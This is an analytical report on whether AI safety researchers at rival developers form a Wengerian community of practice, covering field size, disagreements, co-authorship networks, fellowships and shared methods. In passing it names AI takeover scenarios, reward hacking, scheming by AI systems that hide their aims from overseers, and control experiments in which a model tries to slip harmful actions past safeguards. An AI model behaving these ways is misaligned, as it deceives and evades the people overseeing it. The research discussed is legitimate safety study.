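# Can AI safety researchers employed by competing developers sustain a self-organised community of practice?

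## What is a community of practice, and what does the theory assume about its members?

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to tell what a model is doing and why, and work on training methods that make models behave as people want. Many work for developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others work at universities or at independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or review safety claims. Because the developers compete, the people who best understand a researcher's problem may well work for a rival.

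A community of practice is a group of practitioners who share a concern, interact regularly and learn from one another how to do their work better. The learning theorist Etienne Wenger (now Wenger-Trayner) developed the idea with the anthropologist Jean Lave. Applied to safety researchers at competing developers, it raises two easily confused questions. One is whether the researchers can learn together across company lines. The other is whether their safety norms, meaning their shared expectations about what a careful developer does and doesn't do, can bind the companies. Wenger built the theory to explain learning. It also helps explain norms, but less well.

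### From apprenticeship to a theory of learning

Lave and Wenger coined the term "community of practice" in *Situated Learning* (1991), a book about apprenticeship. They drew on studies of midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, quartermasters in the US Navy, meat cutters in American supermarkets and alcoholics who had stopped drinking. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner recall in *Introduction to communities of practice* (2015) that apprentices learned mostly from journeymen and slightly more advanced apprentices, rather than from a master as most people imagine. Newcomers started with the simplest tasks at the edge of the work and moved inward as they mastered harder ones. Lave and Wenger called this path "legitimate peripheral participation", and they used "community of practice" for the group that served as the apprentice's curriculum.

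Wenger took a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 1990 and found that the field's models could process information but could not account for meaning, as he told Omidvar and Kislov (2013) in *The Evolution of the Communities of Practice Approach*. He said in the same interview that the 1991 book took the community for granted and asked how a person learns to become a member, while his own 1998 book took learning for granted and asked what forms when people learn together. He drew his material for the 1998 book from an office of medical claims processors at a large American insurance company. A later phase of the theory, developed with Beverly Wenger-Trayner, deals with landscapes of neighbouring practices and the people who move among them.

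In the late 1990s, companies had spent heavily on databases meant to store what their staff knew, with disappointing results, and managers wanted to know what they could do with communities of practice. Wenger answered them most fully in a 2002 handbook with Richard McDermott and William Snyder, which offers seven principles for cultivating these communities. The term had described something people do anyway, but now it also described a management tool, and many of the later disputes about the theory stem from this change.

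Wenger conceded to Omidvar and Kislov that reviewers had a fair point when they complained that his big theory rested on a year in one office. He also called himself more of a philosopher than an empirical researcher. In *Communities of practice as a social theory of learning* (Farnsworth, Kleanthous and Wenger-Trayner, 2016), he defends this by arguing that a social theory is neither true nor false, and that research tests whether it is useful for making sense of a case. The theory provides a vocabulary and a list of things to look for, but it doesn't predict whether researchers at rival companies will sustain a community under pressure.

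### Domain, community and practice

The usual definition of a community of practice has three elements. The Wenger-Trayners illustrate one of them with nurses who meet regularly for lunch in a hospital cafeteria, and the same example can illustrate all three.

The domain is the subject a community cares about, and membership implies commitment to it and competence in it. The nurses' domain is the care of patients on their wards, in which the accountant at the next table is not competent. Outsiders may not regard the competence as expertise; the Wenger-Trayners give the example of a youth gang that has become good at surviving on the street. In 1998 Wenger used the phrase "joint enterprise" instead, but he dropped it because business clients kept asking how a community of practice differed from a team, and the phrase did not make the difference clear. He told Farnsworth and colleagues that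 "domain" now marks the area in which a community claims the legitimacy to define competence. A domain is therefore more than a shared topic, because members also hold that they, and not just anybody, can tell good work from bad.

Community, the second element, means the relationships and joint activities through which members help and learn from one another. The nurses build these relationships at their lunches, where one describes a patient who refuses to eat and another remembers a similar case. Over the months, they learn whose advice is worth having and come to care what the others think of them. Nurses who share a job title but never talk to each other are not a community in this sense. Members need not work side by side. The Impressionists often painted alone, but they met in cafés and studios to argue about the style they were inventing.

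The practice consists of the methods, tools, stories and standards that members have developed together. The nurses have built up a stock of cases to draw on when a new patient puzzles them, though they may not realise that their lunch conversations are one of their main sources of knowledge about nursing. Other groups develop their practice more deliberately. The Wenger-Trayners mention windscreen-wiper engineers at a car manufacturer who record their tricks and lessons in a common database. In both cases, a shared practice takes time to develop, so a single conversation with a stranger on an aeroplane doesn't produce one, even if it is full of insight.

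A group can have these elements to different degrees. Wenger (1998), in *Communities of practice*, a short article from the same year as the book, sketches a life cycle. People who face similar situations without a shared practice find one another and explore what they might do together. They become active and build the practice. Later they disperse but still call each other for advice, and at the end the community survives as stories and memorabilia. So a field can be on the way to becoming a community of practice, or past its most active stage as one. The current definition on the website of Wenger-Trayner's *Communities of practice* includes the phrase "sustained learning partnerships", which rules out a burst of contact around a single event.

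### How it differs from a project team

Wenger and Snyder (2000), writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, describe a community of practice as people "informally bound together by shared expertise and passion for a joint enterprise". They distinguish it from a project team, which managers create for a specific project, staff according to what each person can contribute, and dissolve when the project ends. Members of a community of practice, they write, select themselves, set their own agenda and find their own leaders. They carry on for as long as they get something out of it, and they invite newcomers on a gut sense of whether the person fits.

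Their best example comes from a Hill's Pet Nutrition factory in Richmond, Indiana. Line technicians there met every week, with a "mayor" they had chosen themselves. One technician, John, wanted to replace a troublesome conveyor belt with pneumatic tubes. Senior managers doubted the new technology and thought the belt would work if people operated it properly. The group thought the idea was sound and encouraged John to keep pushing, and he added evidence from colleagues in other plants to his proposal. Roger, a technician with a background in plumbing, came in hours before his night shift to go over it. He confirmed the evidence from his own experience and offered to join John the next time he went to management. A year later the company installed the tubes, and downtime and wasted pet food fell.

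The technicians won that argument against their managers' first judgement, on a technical matter they understood better. But they had to persuade people who could still refuse, their proposal saved the company money, and the plant gave them time to meet and paid bonuses tied to its performance. If the tubes had made the factory safer but slower, the technicians would have had the same standing as experts but probably a worse chance of success. A community of practice can improve what an employer knows. Getting an employer to accept a loss is harder, and this example does not show whether a community can do it.

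### How members set norms and enforce them

A company can write down a standard, but the people who do the work still have to decide what meeting it involves. *Communities of practice and social learning systems* (Wenger, 1999) gives the example of an insurance office. The employer may require an employee to process thirty-three medical claims a day, but the employee and their colleagues work out from day to day what competence this takes in practice.

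In outline, members of a community of practice work within sight of one another, or at least talk about their work. Whatever a member does or proposes is a claim to competence, which the others may accept, reject or amend. The accepted claims gradually form what Wenger calls a regime of competence, the criteria by which people recognise one another as members. Suppose a nurse comes to lunch with a better way of turning a patient in bed. The others try it, or explain why it will hurt somebody's back, and when a student asks a month later they pass on the version they settled on. By then, turning a patient this way is part of being a good nurse there. The nurses set this norm without a manager, and they hold one another to it because each wants to keep the others' respect.

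People at the lunch table have few ways to penalise a colleague who ignores the norm. They can't cut that person's pay, but they can criticise them, stop asking for their opinion and stop sharing stories with them. These are peer sanctions, penalties that members impose on someone who breaks a norm, and a community of practice has no others of its own. In the 1999 essay, Wenger describes how an organisation that hoards its knowledge soon looks as if it takes more than it gives, and how the others progressively leave it out of the exchanges that matter.

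Wenger returned to the strength of such penalties in *Communities of practice and social learning systems* (2022), an essay first printed in 2010. He distinguishes vertical accountability, which works through hierarchy, budgets, policies and audits, from horizontal accountability, which works through peer recognition, reputation and commitment to learning together. He insists that the horizontal kind is "no less binding and operative" than the formal kind. He gives no measurements, and his own account of identity suggests that peers have a hold on a person to the extent that the person identifies with them. Someone who badly wants to belong will find it painful if the community keeps rejecting their claims. He told Farnsworth and colleagues that someone who does not care about the group will look for an identity elsewhere.

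A community of safety researchers may be unable to enforce a norm about what a company should do, because its members can sanction each other but may have no influence over the person who makes the decision. A researcher whose professional standing depends largely on the respect of other safety researchers may care a great deal about their opinion, but a chief executive need not care at all. Wenger treats management as a practice with its own standards of competence, and warns that a claim which succeeds inside one community may not succeed outside it.

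He also admits that the two kinds of accountability are barely visible to each other, and compares them to two planes that meet in a thin line. In one organisation, the person in charge of cultivating communities got round this by writing to an employee's manager whenever peers recognised the employee as a valued contributor. This is sensible inside one company, but a letter thanking an employee for helping a competitor might get the employee into trouble.

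The process also does not favour good norms over bad ones. Wenger noticed that the claims processors, whose job had low status, took care not to be more interested in it than they had to be. A member could betray the group by knowing too much or by withholding crucial knowledge, so their regime of competence demanded both generosity and a certain indifference. He remarks that witch-hunts were community practices too. In the later essay he adds that a self-governed community can reproduce racism or corruption, or settle into collective mediocrity. If safety researchers at competing developers do form a community of practice, one still has to find out whether its norms are strict.

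### Shared interests and voluntary membership

The texts support only weaker versions of the assumptions that members of a community of practice share interests and join voluntarily. The stronger versions would exclude employees of rival companies from the start, because their employers' interests clash and their employers have a say in whom they talk to.

Members must care about the community's domain, but they need not gain from the same outcomes or even agree about much. Wenger writes that a partnership for learning may be "tempestuous and full of conflicts", and that partners need to trust one another's experience of the practice, though they need not trust each other with their bank accounts. The Wenger-Trayners list harmony among the myths about communities of practice, and they suspect groupthink or silenced voices where there is no conflict at all. According to the 1999 essay, a company's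 "most threatening competitor" may be its "best partner" for learning.

Rivalry, then, does not contradict the theory, but the examples in these texts hardly test the theory among rivals. Wenger's remark about competitors advises companies on how to behave in an industry, and he supports it with no case in which the employees of rivals kept a common norm. The 1998 article's example of communities across company boundaries is engineers who work for suppliers and buyers, firms that need each other. Wenger and Snyder mention the Business Roundtable, where the chief executives of different companies discuss public policy, but chief executives can decide for themselves whether to attend. The 2015 introduction opens with internal auditors from governments in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, who had met thirty-four times in seven years and had written manuals that their profession lacked. Few of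 the original members remained, so the case shows that a community can outlast its founders. It does not show that a community can span rivals, because no government in the region loses when a neighbour audits its own ministries better.

Voluntary membership is more complicated, because Wenger's position seems to differ between 1998 and 2015. In the 1998 article, he calls communities of practice "fundamentally self-organizing systems". He argues that even when members comply with an outside order, the community, not the order, produces the practice, because members have to work out what complying means. The article also bases membership on participation rather than official status, so a community can extend across hierarchies and institutions. For example, one of the imagined engineers at the start of the article still calls Julie, a former colleague who remains a member even though she now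 works for a supplier.

In 2015 the Wenger-Trayners put the sentence "Communities of practice are always self-organizing" on their list of myths and marked it "False". They write that some communities do organise themselves and work very well, but most need some cultivation if members are to get value for their time. This is compatible with the 1998 claim, which was about who produces the practice, whereas the later one is about who books the room, sets the agenda and keeps people coming. The 1998 article also acknowledged that some communities need careful seeding. The two texts agree outright on members from several organisations.

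The theory's view of the employer's role has shifted further. In 1998 Wenger wrote that most communities of practice exist whether or not the organisation recognises them, and that some might wither if it looked at them too closely. By 2015 the theory held that the organisation usually has to recognise the value of taking part, "otherwise members will not bother". That requirement is awkward for a community spanning rival companies, because no single organisation can provide the recognition. The 1998 article offers a useful scale, on which a community may be unrecognised by the organisation, "bootlegged" (visible only to a circle in the know), legitimised, strategic, or able to transform the organisation itself. Wenger had one company in mind, but a community across several could be legitimised at one and bootlegged at another, and its members would have to follow the stricter regime.

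The cases also show that joining need not be a free choice. The claims processors Wenger studied worked in one office because an insurance company had hired them. At American Management Systems, a consulting firm that Wenger and Snyder describe with approval, a manager had to recognise an employee as an expert before the employee could join a community. Members had to complete one project a year, such as documenting a best practice, to stay. The same article describes communities at the World Bank where membership was open and people decided how much to take part. Wenger and Snyder count both as communities of practice.

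Membership is still voluntary in the sense that nobody can order a person to contribute what they know. A member is anyone who takes part, which means contributing something of their own. An employer cannot expel a member directly, because there is no membership list to remove them from. But it can end someone's membership by stopping them from taking part, whether by filling their time, forbidding certain conversations, or withdrawing access without which they would have little to talk about.

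### The objection that the theory neglects power

Critics have made roughly this point for more than twenty years. In *Re-Embedding Situatedness* (2003), Contu and Willmott argue that Lave and Wenger had begun in 1991 to see power relations as a medium of learning, but that later users of the idea lost sight of this because managers wanted to harness communities of practice. They also argue that power relations both enable and constrain learning at work, and that these relations are unstable in capitalist work organisations. Andrew Cox, who compared four founding texts in the *Journal of Information Science* in 2005, thought that humdrum workplaces like the claims office breed alienation, and saw their informal groups as a form of opposition to management's control. In *Limits to Communities of Practice* (2006), Joanne Roberts included power, trust and people's existing dispositions among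 the matters that the approach had treated too lightly. Trust matters most where people can lose something by talking, as employees of competitors can.

In his 2010 reply, Wenger concedes that his theory is about learning and is not a political theory, but he denies that it leaves out power. Somebody decides who counts as competent, and he treats a struggle over that decision as a struggle for power, both within a community and between communities. He also argues that people under even the tightest control still have to make sense of their instructions, which he calls a small opening, or crack. Their practice is therefore a response to power rather than simply its product.

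Workplace studies suggest that communities of practice can form without management's direction and can collapse when managers try to control them. In a 1990 study, the anthropologist Julian Orr followed technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. The company supposed that each technician worked alone from the service manual, but they met for breakfast and traded stories about particular machines, and these stories contained much of what they needed to know. In 2005, Thompson described a group of forty web designers at a large technology firm that had thrived on freedom from the usual rules. When the company added 140 trainees, documentation and controls on billable hours, the original members withdrew their commitment and the community collapsed. In 2004, Gongla and Rizzuto reported on twenty-five communities at IBM that had disappeared over six years. Some had shut down or become official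 units, while others had continued outside working hours, out of management's view.

So an employer that tries to command a community of practice may end up with a community in name only. I think this reply holds only while the employer wants the community's cooperation. The web designers and the IBM staff each had a single employer, which valued what they knew and had reason to regret losing it. A company that would prefer its researchers not to share a norm with a competitor's researchers loses nothing it wanted when they fall silent. Researchers who hide their community can still learn from each other, but Wenger lists "having an impact" among the difficulties of bootlegged communities, and a norm that its holders dare not state in public will do little to restrain a company.

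In an interview with Farnsworth and colleagues, Etienne Wenger-Trayner agreed with the wider criticism that the theory leaves out the structures of power in society: "That's not what the theory is about." He suggested that researchers combine it with a theory that does cover them, such as Pierre Bourdieu's sociology of how social hierarchies reproduce themselves. This seems right, because the theory explains how colleagues come to share a standard, but not what happens when an employer objects. Explaining that requires looking at contracts, dismissal and what the employer stands to lose.

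Wenger's account of the individual is more helpful here than his critics allow. He holds that a person belongs to several communities at once and is answerable to each. He asks whether a nurse should be accountable to research, management, the curriculum, the regulator or close colleagues. Often the answer depends on the case, and the nurse has to decide on the spot. A safety researcher employed by a developer is in the same position, answerable both to a manager and to peers at other companies who judge the work by their own standards. These obligations usually do not conflict. The theory describes the strain when they do, but it does not predict which will prevail, and the employer starts with an advantage because it pays the researcher's salary.

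### Network of practice, epistemic community, profession

Other terms also describe people who do similar work in different places. A network of practice, as John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid use the term, consists of everyone who does the same kind of work and can learn from the others through journals, conferences and mailing lists, though most of them will never meet. An epistemic community, a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularised in the study of international policy, is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and values and whose advice carries authority with policymakers. A profession is an occupation whose organised members control entry and training and can discipline or exclude those who break its rules, usually with legal backing.

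The choice of term affects what one should expect of a group. A network of practice can spread a technique quickly but can do little about anyone who misuses it. An epistemic community can get its way by persuading governments. A profession can take away a licence, and it is the only one of the groups named here with a penalty that an employer must take into account directly. Wenger advises against asking whether a group is a network or a community, since most groups are partly both, with the connections that make a network and the identification with a domain that makes a community. A large network of practice may contain small, dense clusters of people who deal with one another all the time, and these clusters are the place to look for communities of practice.

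### Five conditions for judging the case

These points suggest which conditions would have to hold for safety researchers at competing developers to form a community of practice that maintains safety norms.

1. **A common domain.** The researchers care about the same subject and claim the competence to judge work in it, whichever company pays them.
2. **Regular engagement.** They deal with one another directly and repeatedly. Reading a rival's papers is not enough.
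3. **A shared practice.** They have developed methods, tools, stories and standards together, and people at more than one company use them.
4. **Membership that an employer cannot end.** A researcher whom a company dismisses, or orders to keep quiet, can still take part in some worthwhile way, and peers still recognise that person as one of them.
5. **Peer sanctions strong enough to protect a norm.** Criticism, lost standing or refusal to collaborate costs more than breaking the norm gains, and the cost reaches whoever takes the decision.

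Wenger defines a community of practice by three elements: a common domain, regular engagement and a shared practice. A group that has all three can learn together. His definition does not require secure membership or effective sanctions, and the claims processors he studied were a community of practice even though they would have had neither. Both belong on the list because this report concerns norms as well as learning, and a norm is tested when following it puts an employer at a disadvantage.

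## Do safety researchers at rival AI companies already form a community of practice?

Members of a community of practice need to know whose judgement is worth having. This is easier in a small field, and AI safety is still small. By one estimate from September 2025, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate is based on a hand-made list of organisations with a rough headcount for each. An academic who commented on it thought it was too low, because many people do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation.

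Estimates of how many of these people work for developers differ widely. The same list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, or about one in seven of the total. A Bloomberg column from March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives a separate rough estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff at four developers with more than 11,000 employees between them, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months, so the two counts almost certainly define safety work differently. If all 373 did technical research, developers would employ about two-fifths of the technical field. Even then, most of the people a developer's safety researcher could learn from would not work for a developer.

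### Do they agree on what the problem is?

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. The answers show in detail how far safety researchers shared a domain at the time, and the field was more divided than an outsider might suppose.

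Seven of the 17 respondents accepted, to some degree, the best-known catastrophe scenario, in which a capable AI system seizes control in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. Two argued against it. One of them, Alex Turner, said that language models had proved good at working out what people mean, and that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more about an extreme and lasting concentration of wealth and power, which she put at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banking and law depend on. On remedies, eight respondents stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, while two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Three wanted to slow AI development, and one explicitly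 opposed this.

The counts show only how many respondents raised a point, since not every topic came up in every interview. The sample also wasn't representative. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation that many respondents criticised. The interviews are old by the field's standards, dating from when GPT-4 was the usual example of an advanced model.

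People who disagree in this way can still share a domain, as long as they accept one another as competent to judge the subject. Turner knew the takeover story well enough to say which of its assumptions had failed, and someone who believed the story would have had to answer him. An accountant eating lunch with the nurses could not have argued with them about a patient in the same way.

### Does safety work at a developer count?

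A more serious disagreement is over whether some members should be in the field at all. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one community, with Exxon working on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety", and everybody going to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this because two of its biggest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies working to make AI more capable. Daniel Filan drew the same comparison in his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Five of the 17 respondents thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad.

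Alexander still favoured keeping the alliance. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm the ones that respond to shame, and hand their lead to competitors who cared less. Safety researchers would lose the funding and the access to new models that friendly companies provide. They would also alienate other AI researchers, from whom the field has to recruit, and lose the chance to agree stopgap measures with the companies.

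The argument assumes that the leading companies are more careful than the ones behind them, and that safety researchers on the inside change what their employers do. The second assumption has some support. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), safety researchers inside the developers had won significant computing power for their work, and researchers were quick to criticise a company whose safeguards they thought too weak. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reported that by October 2026 elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies.

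Critics reply that a company can tolerate all this and keep racing. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer uses its safety research to make the rest of its work look responsible. Felix de Simone of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) includes a complaint to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that some of the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs it listed under AI safety were closer to lobbying or engineering support.

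Safety research can't be cleanly separated from work that makes AI more capable, because a better understanding of a model helps with both. Ajeya Cotra said in an interview that a lot of useful safety work would speed AI up somewhat and was worth doing anyway. She compared it to clearing fog for drivers, who can then go faster towards piles of gold but would otherwise hit spikes or go over a cliff. Some safety researchers also move into capabilities work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three former fellows of a large training programme for safety researchers said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of those two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". Publications can't settle how much of a developer's research is about safety either. A commenter on *How Much of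 AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that developers rarely share the research that makes their best models more capable.

This dispute threatens a common domain more than the one about takeover does, because it concerns who gets to define competence. Somebody who thinks a company's safety team mainly protects its employer's reputation has little reason to accept that team's idea of good practice. Most people in the field don't appear to hold that view. Three of the interviewer's respondents complained that the safety community was too cosy with the big companies, which would make little sense if their colleagues treated company researchers as outsiders.

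### Who works with whom

Members of a community in Wenger's sense must interact with one another as well as care about the same subject. Joint papers are the easiest of these interactions to count. A group of doctoral students in the social sciences studied co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which they picked by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students linked every two people who had written a paper together, and gave less weight to links from papers with more authors. Each link from a paper with n authors has a weight of 1/√(n − 1), which is 1 for two authors and one quarter for seventeen.

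Over 95 per cent of the authors were in one connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. To find out who connects the network, the students used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chains between other people. Removing someone with a high score would leave many others further apart or cut off.

People who appeared under more than one affiliation made up less than 10 per cent of all authors but more than 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. (These figures can both be right only if the group above that percentile is much smaller than a quarter of all authors. A large tie at zero would explain this, since anyone with a single paper in the set scores zero.) Most of these go-betweens had changed institutions in mid-career, often moving between a university and a company.

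In the students' map of institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had each contributed more papers than any university or non-profit. But the elite universities ranked far above them on a measure that credits institutions for having well-connected partners. The companies' researchers mostly write with their own colleagues. The students concluded that AI safety looks less like a unified field than a "trading zone", where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain autonomous.

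The 95 per cent figure does not show that employees of competing developers work together. If a researcher at Anthropic and a researcher at OpenAI have each written a paper with the same professor at Berkeley, a chain of co-authors connects them, though they may never have spoken. Someone who wrote one paper at OpenAI and the next at Anthropic also connects the two companies, even if nobody at one has worked with anybody at the other. Co-authorship also leaves out most of what Wenger cares about, such as conversations over lunch and requests for advice, and it can't show whether people trust each other's judgement.

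One reader pointed out that adding the papers listed by the main fellowship programmes would more than double the sample. The students accepted that universities might look more central than they are, because fellows may give their graduate school as their affiliation even when their mentor works in industry. They published the network to collect corrections, and a larger sample might change the findings.

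### Where they meet

*Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview project, began because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". The nurses in the hospital cafeteria also shared ideas informally, but they all worked for the same hospital.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), the journalist Celia Ford described where these conversations happen. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Ford thought it hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a leading AI company. Online, many meet on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a movement for clearer reasoning, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Writers join the Alignment Forum by earning "significant trust" from existing members, usually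 by posting good work on LessWrong first. The moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient. Wenger would see this as a community deciding for itself who is competent, whatever their employers think.

Fellowships bring in newcomers and put researchers from rival companies into the same programme. MATS, a non-profit whose fellows each work on a research project under an experienced mentor, publishes the most figures. Its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks from 28 September, mainly in Berkeley and London, and it advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before the summer programme, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, who had produced more than 150 papers between them. About 80 per cent of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. The fellowship is close to what Lave and Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation,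 because fellows start with a limited piece of real work and learn from their mentor and the other fellows what counts as a good result.

The field may have too many newcomers for each experienced researcher, though. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish research fellowships during the year, several times the estimated number of technical researchers in 2025. It also found a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Lave and Wenger's apprentices learned their standards from people slightly ahead of them, and a field growing this quickly has few such people for each beginner.

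### What they have in common in their work

A practice is the hardest of the three elements to build quickly, and safety researchers have had about ten years to develop one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose authors came from Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned a largely philosophical worry into five technical problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people can't easily check. Researchers at every major developer still use both terms. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

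Methods have spread in the same way. Researchers at several companies and at the independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and "red-team" them, which means attacking them to find out how they fail. Some of the tools are free for anyone to use. The UK's AI Security Institute has released Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and Neel Nanda, who has worked on interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote a popular open library for looking inside language models. Developers also publish similar kinds of document. A system card describes a new model, the tests its makers ran and what they found. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The field borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

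Researchers at rival companies also use some of the same experimental designs. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. In another, one team has a model try to get harmful actions past safeguards while a second team improves the safeguards, and the researchers measure how often the harmful actions get through. A safety researcher who changes employer will recognise both designs, but the new employer's models, code and unpublished results will be unfamiliar.

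Researchers agree less about standards for good work than about tools. When the interviewer asked in 2023 and 2024 which research would reduce risk the most, six respondents chose mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, and two spoke against it. Transformer reported that by late 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had called the surge of interest in the method "misguided", and Google DeepMind was scaling back some of its work on it. Researchers at different organisations were at least arguing about the same method and what would count as success.

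### The divide from AI ethics

The boundaries of the community are clearest where it meets AI ethics, which studies how AI systems discriminate, who is accountable for them and whom they harm now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), by Roytburg and Miller, measures how separate the two fields are. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow more than 102,000 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled researchers by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

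They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people with the same label. After following chains of co-authors for five steps, they could connect only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The links between the fields also depended on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from safety to ethics.

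Most of the concentration in that last figure comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. With shuffled labels, the top 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the paths. About half of the authors in the map also had keywords from both fields in their papers. The evidence for some separation is good, but "schism", the word Roytburg and Miller use, seems too strong. They also left out preprints and company reports, where developers' researchers publish much of their work.

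The difference in method may matter more than the counts. Safety researchers attack a model to provoke a catastrophic failure, whereas ethics researchers audit a system in use to see whom it treats unfairly. In Wenger's terms, the two groups have different regimes of competence, and a good result in one may seem irrelevant in the other. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the technical agenda of AI safety inadequate for critical questions. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. A norm that every safety researcher accepts may therefore omit something that other competent people consider basic care.

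### The charge of insularity

People inside the field make a similar complaint. Eight of the 17 respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought AI safety was too insular. Two of them wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought their colleagues undervalued other disciplines. Ford, writing in Transformer, traced the problem to the same features that make the field efficient. Researchers who know one another can skip the formalities and share results in days, while even a fast conference takes about three months. But many of them live in the same few neighbourhoods and depend on the same few donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Ford worried that people in this setting mistake groupthink for truth.

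The clearest example concerns "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Ford cites a group of researchers who compared work on scheming with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when investigators who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. The group wrote that most papers on scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The engineer Eric Drexler sees a more basic blind spot in the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, a single creature with a drive to survive. If Drexler is right, researchers at several rival companies share this error, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

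Readers of Transformer replied that the picture was out of date. Training organisations had begun to advertise for recruits on LinkedIn, the UK's AI Security Institute had pushed to involve traditional academics, and most MATS fellows now published at mainstream conferences. One reader doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. These replies suggest that the field is easier to enter than it was, but they don't show how it treats newcomers who disagree with it. An anonymous commenter on a later Transformer article said that newcomers who do not accept "the doom thinking" are made to feel crazy or ostracised. One such comment proves little, but if the experience is common, the field already has working peer sanctions and applies them to beliefs as well as conduct.

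### One community or several?

The field is too large and divided to be one community of practice. It is closer to what Brown and Duguid call a network of practice, most of whose members never meet. Smaller groups within it, such as people who test models for dangerous abilities or try to understand their internal workings, fit Wenger's definition much better. Each has its own methods, and its members know who is good at them. These groups overlap because people move between them and meet in the same buildings, forums and fellowships.

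It is less certain whether the groups span rival companies. Friendships, fellowship programmes and the careers of the go-betweens all cross company lines, but the co-authorship data suggest that much of the formal collaboration between a developer and the rest of the field goes through universities and non-profits. Two researchers at competing developers are more likely to meet as mentors in the same fellowship, or through an academic they have both written papers with, than on a project their employers set up together. These contacts are enough for them to learn the same methods and form opinions of each other's work, but the contacts depend on a fairly small number of intermediaries and on employers who let researchers spend time with outsiders.

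## What do researchers share across company lines, and what do the companies hold back?

A safety researcher who asks a friend at another developer for advice may be asking for something the friend's employer considers its property. Much of what makes a researcher good is know-how, practical knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which plausible way of running an experiment will waste a month. Researchers have studied how engineers in older industries responded when competitors asked them for know-how.

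### Engineers who helped their competitors

The best-known study concerns American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) draws on interviews with managers at eleven of the roughly forty producers: the four largest, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which interviewees had named as an exception.

Managers at the other ten firms all said their staff routinely traded know-how the firm considered proprietary, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent people to a competitor's plant to help set up unfamiliar equipment. More often, an engineer with a problem rang somebody they had met at a conference. The person who took the call judged how valuable the answer would be to a competitor and refused if it was vital. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely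 to know something worth having later, they helped. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but people felt strongly that they should return them, and managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral said that exchange "must be reciprocal".

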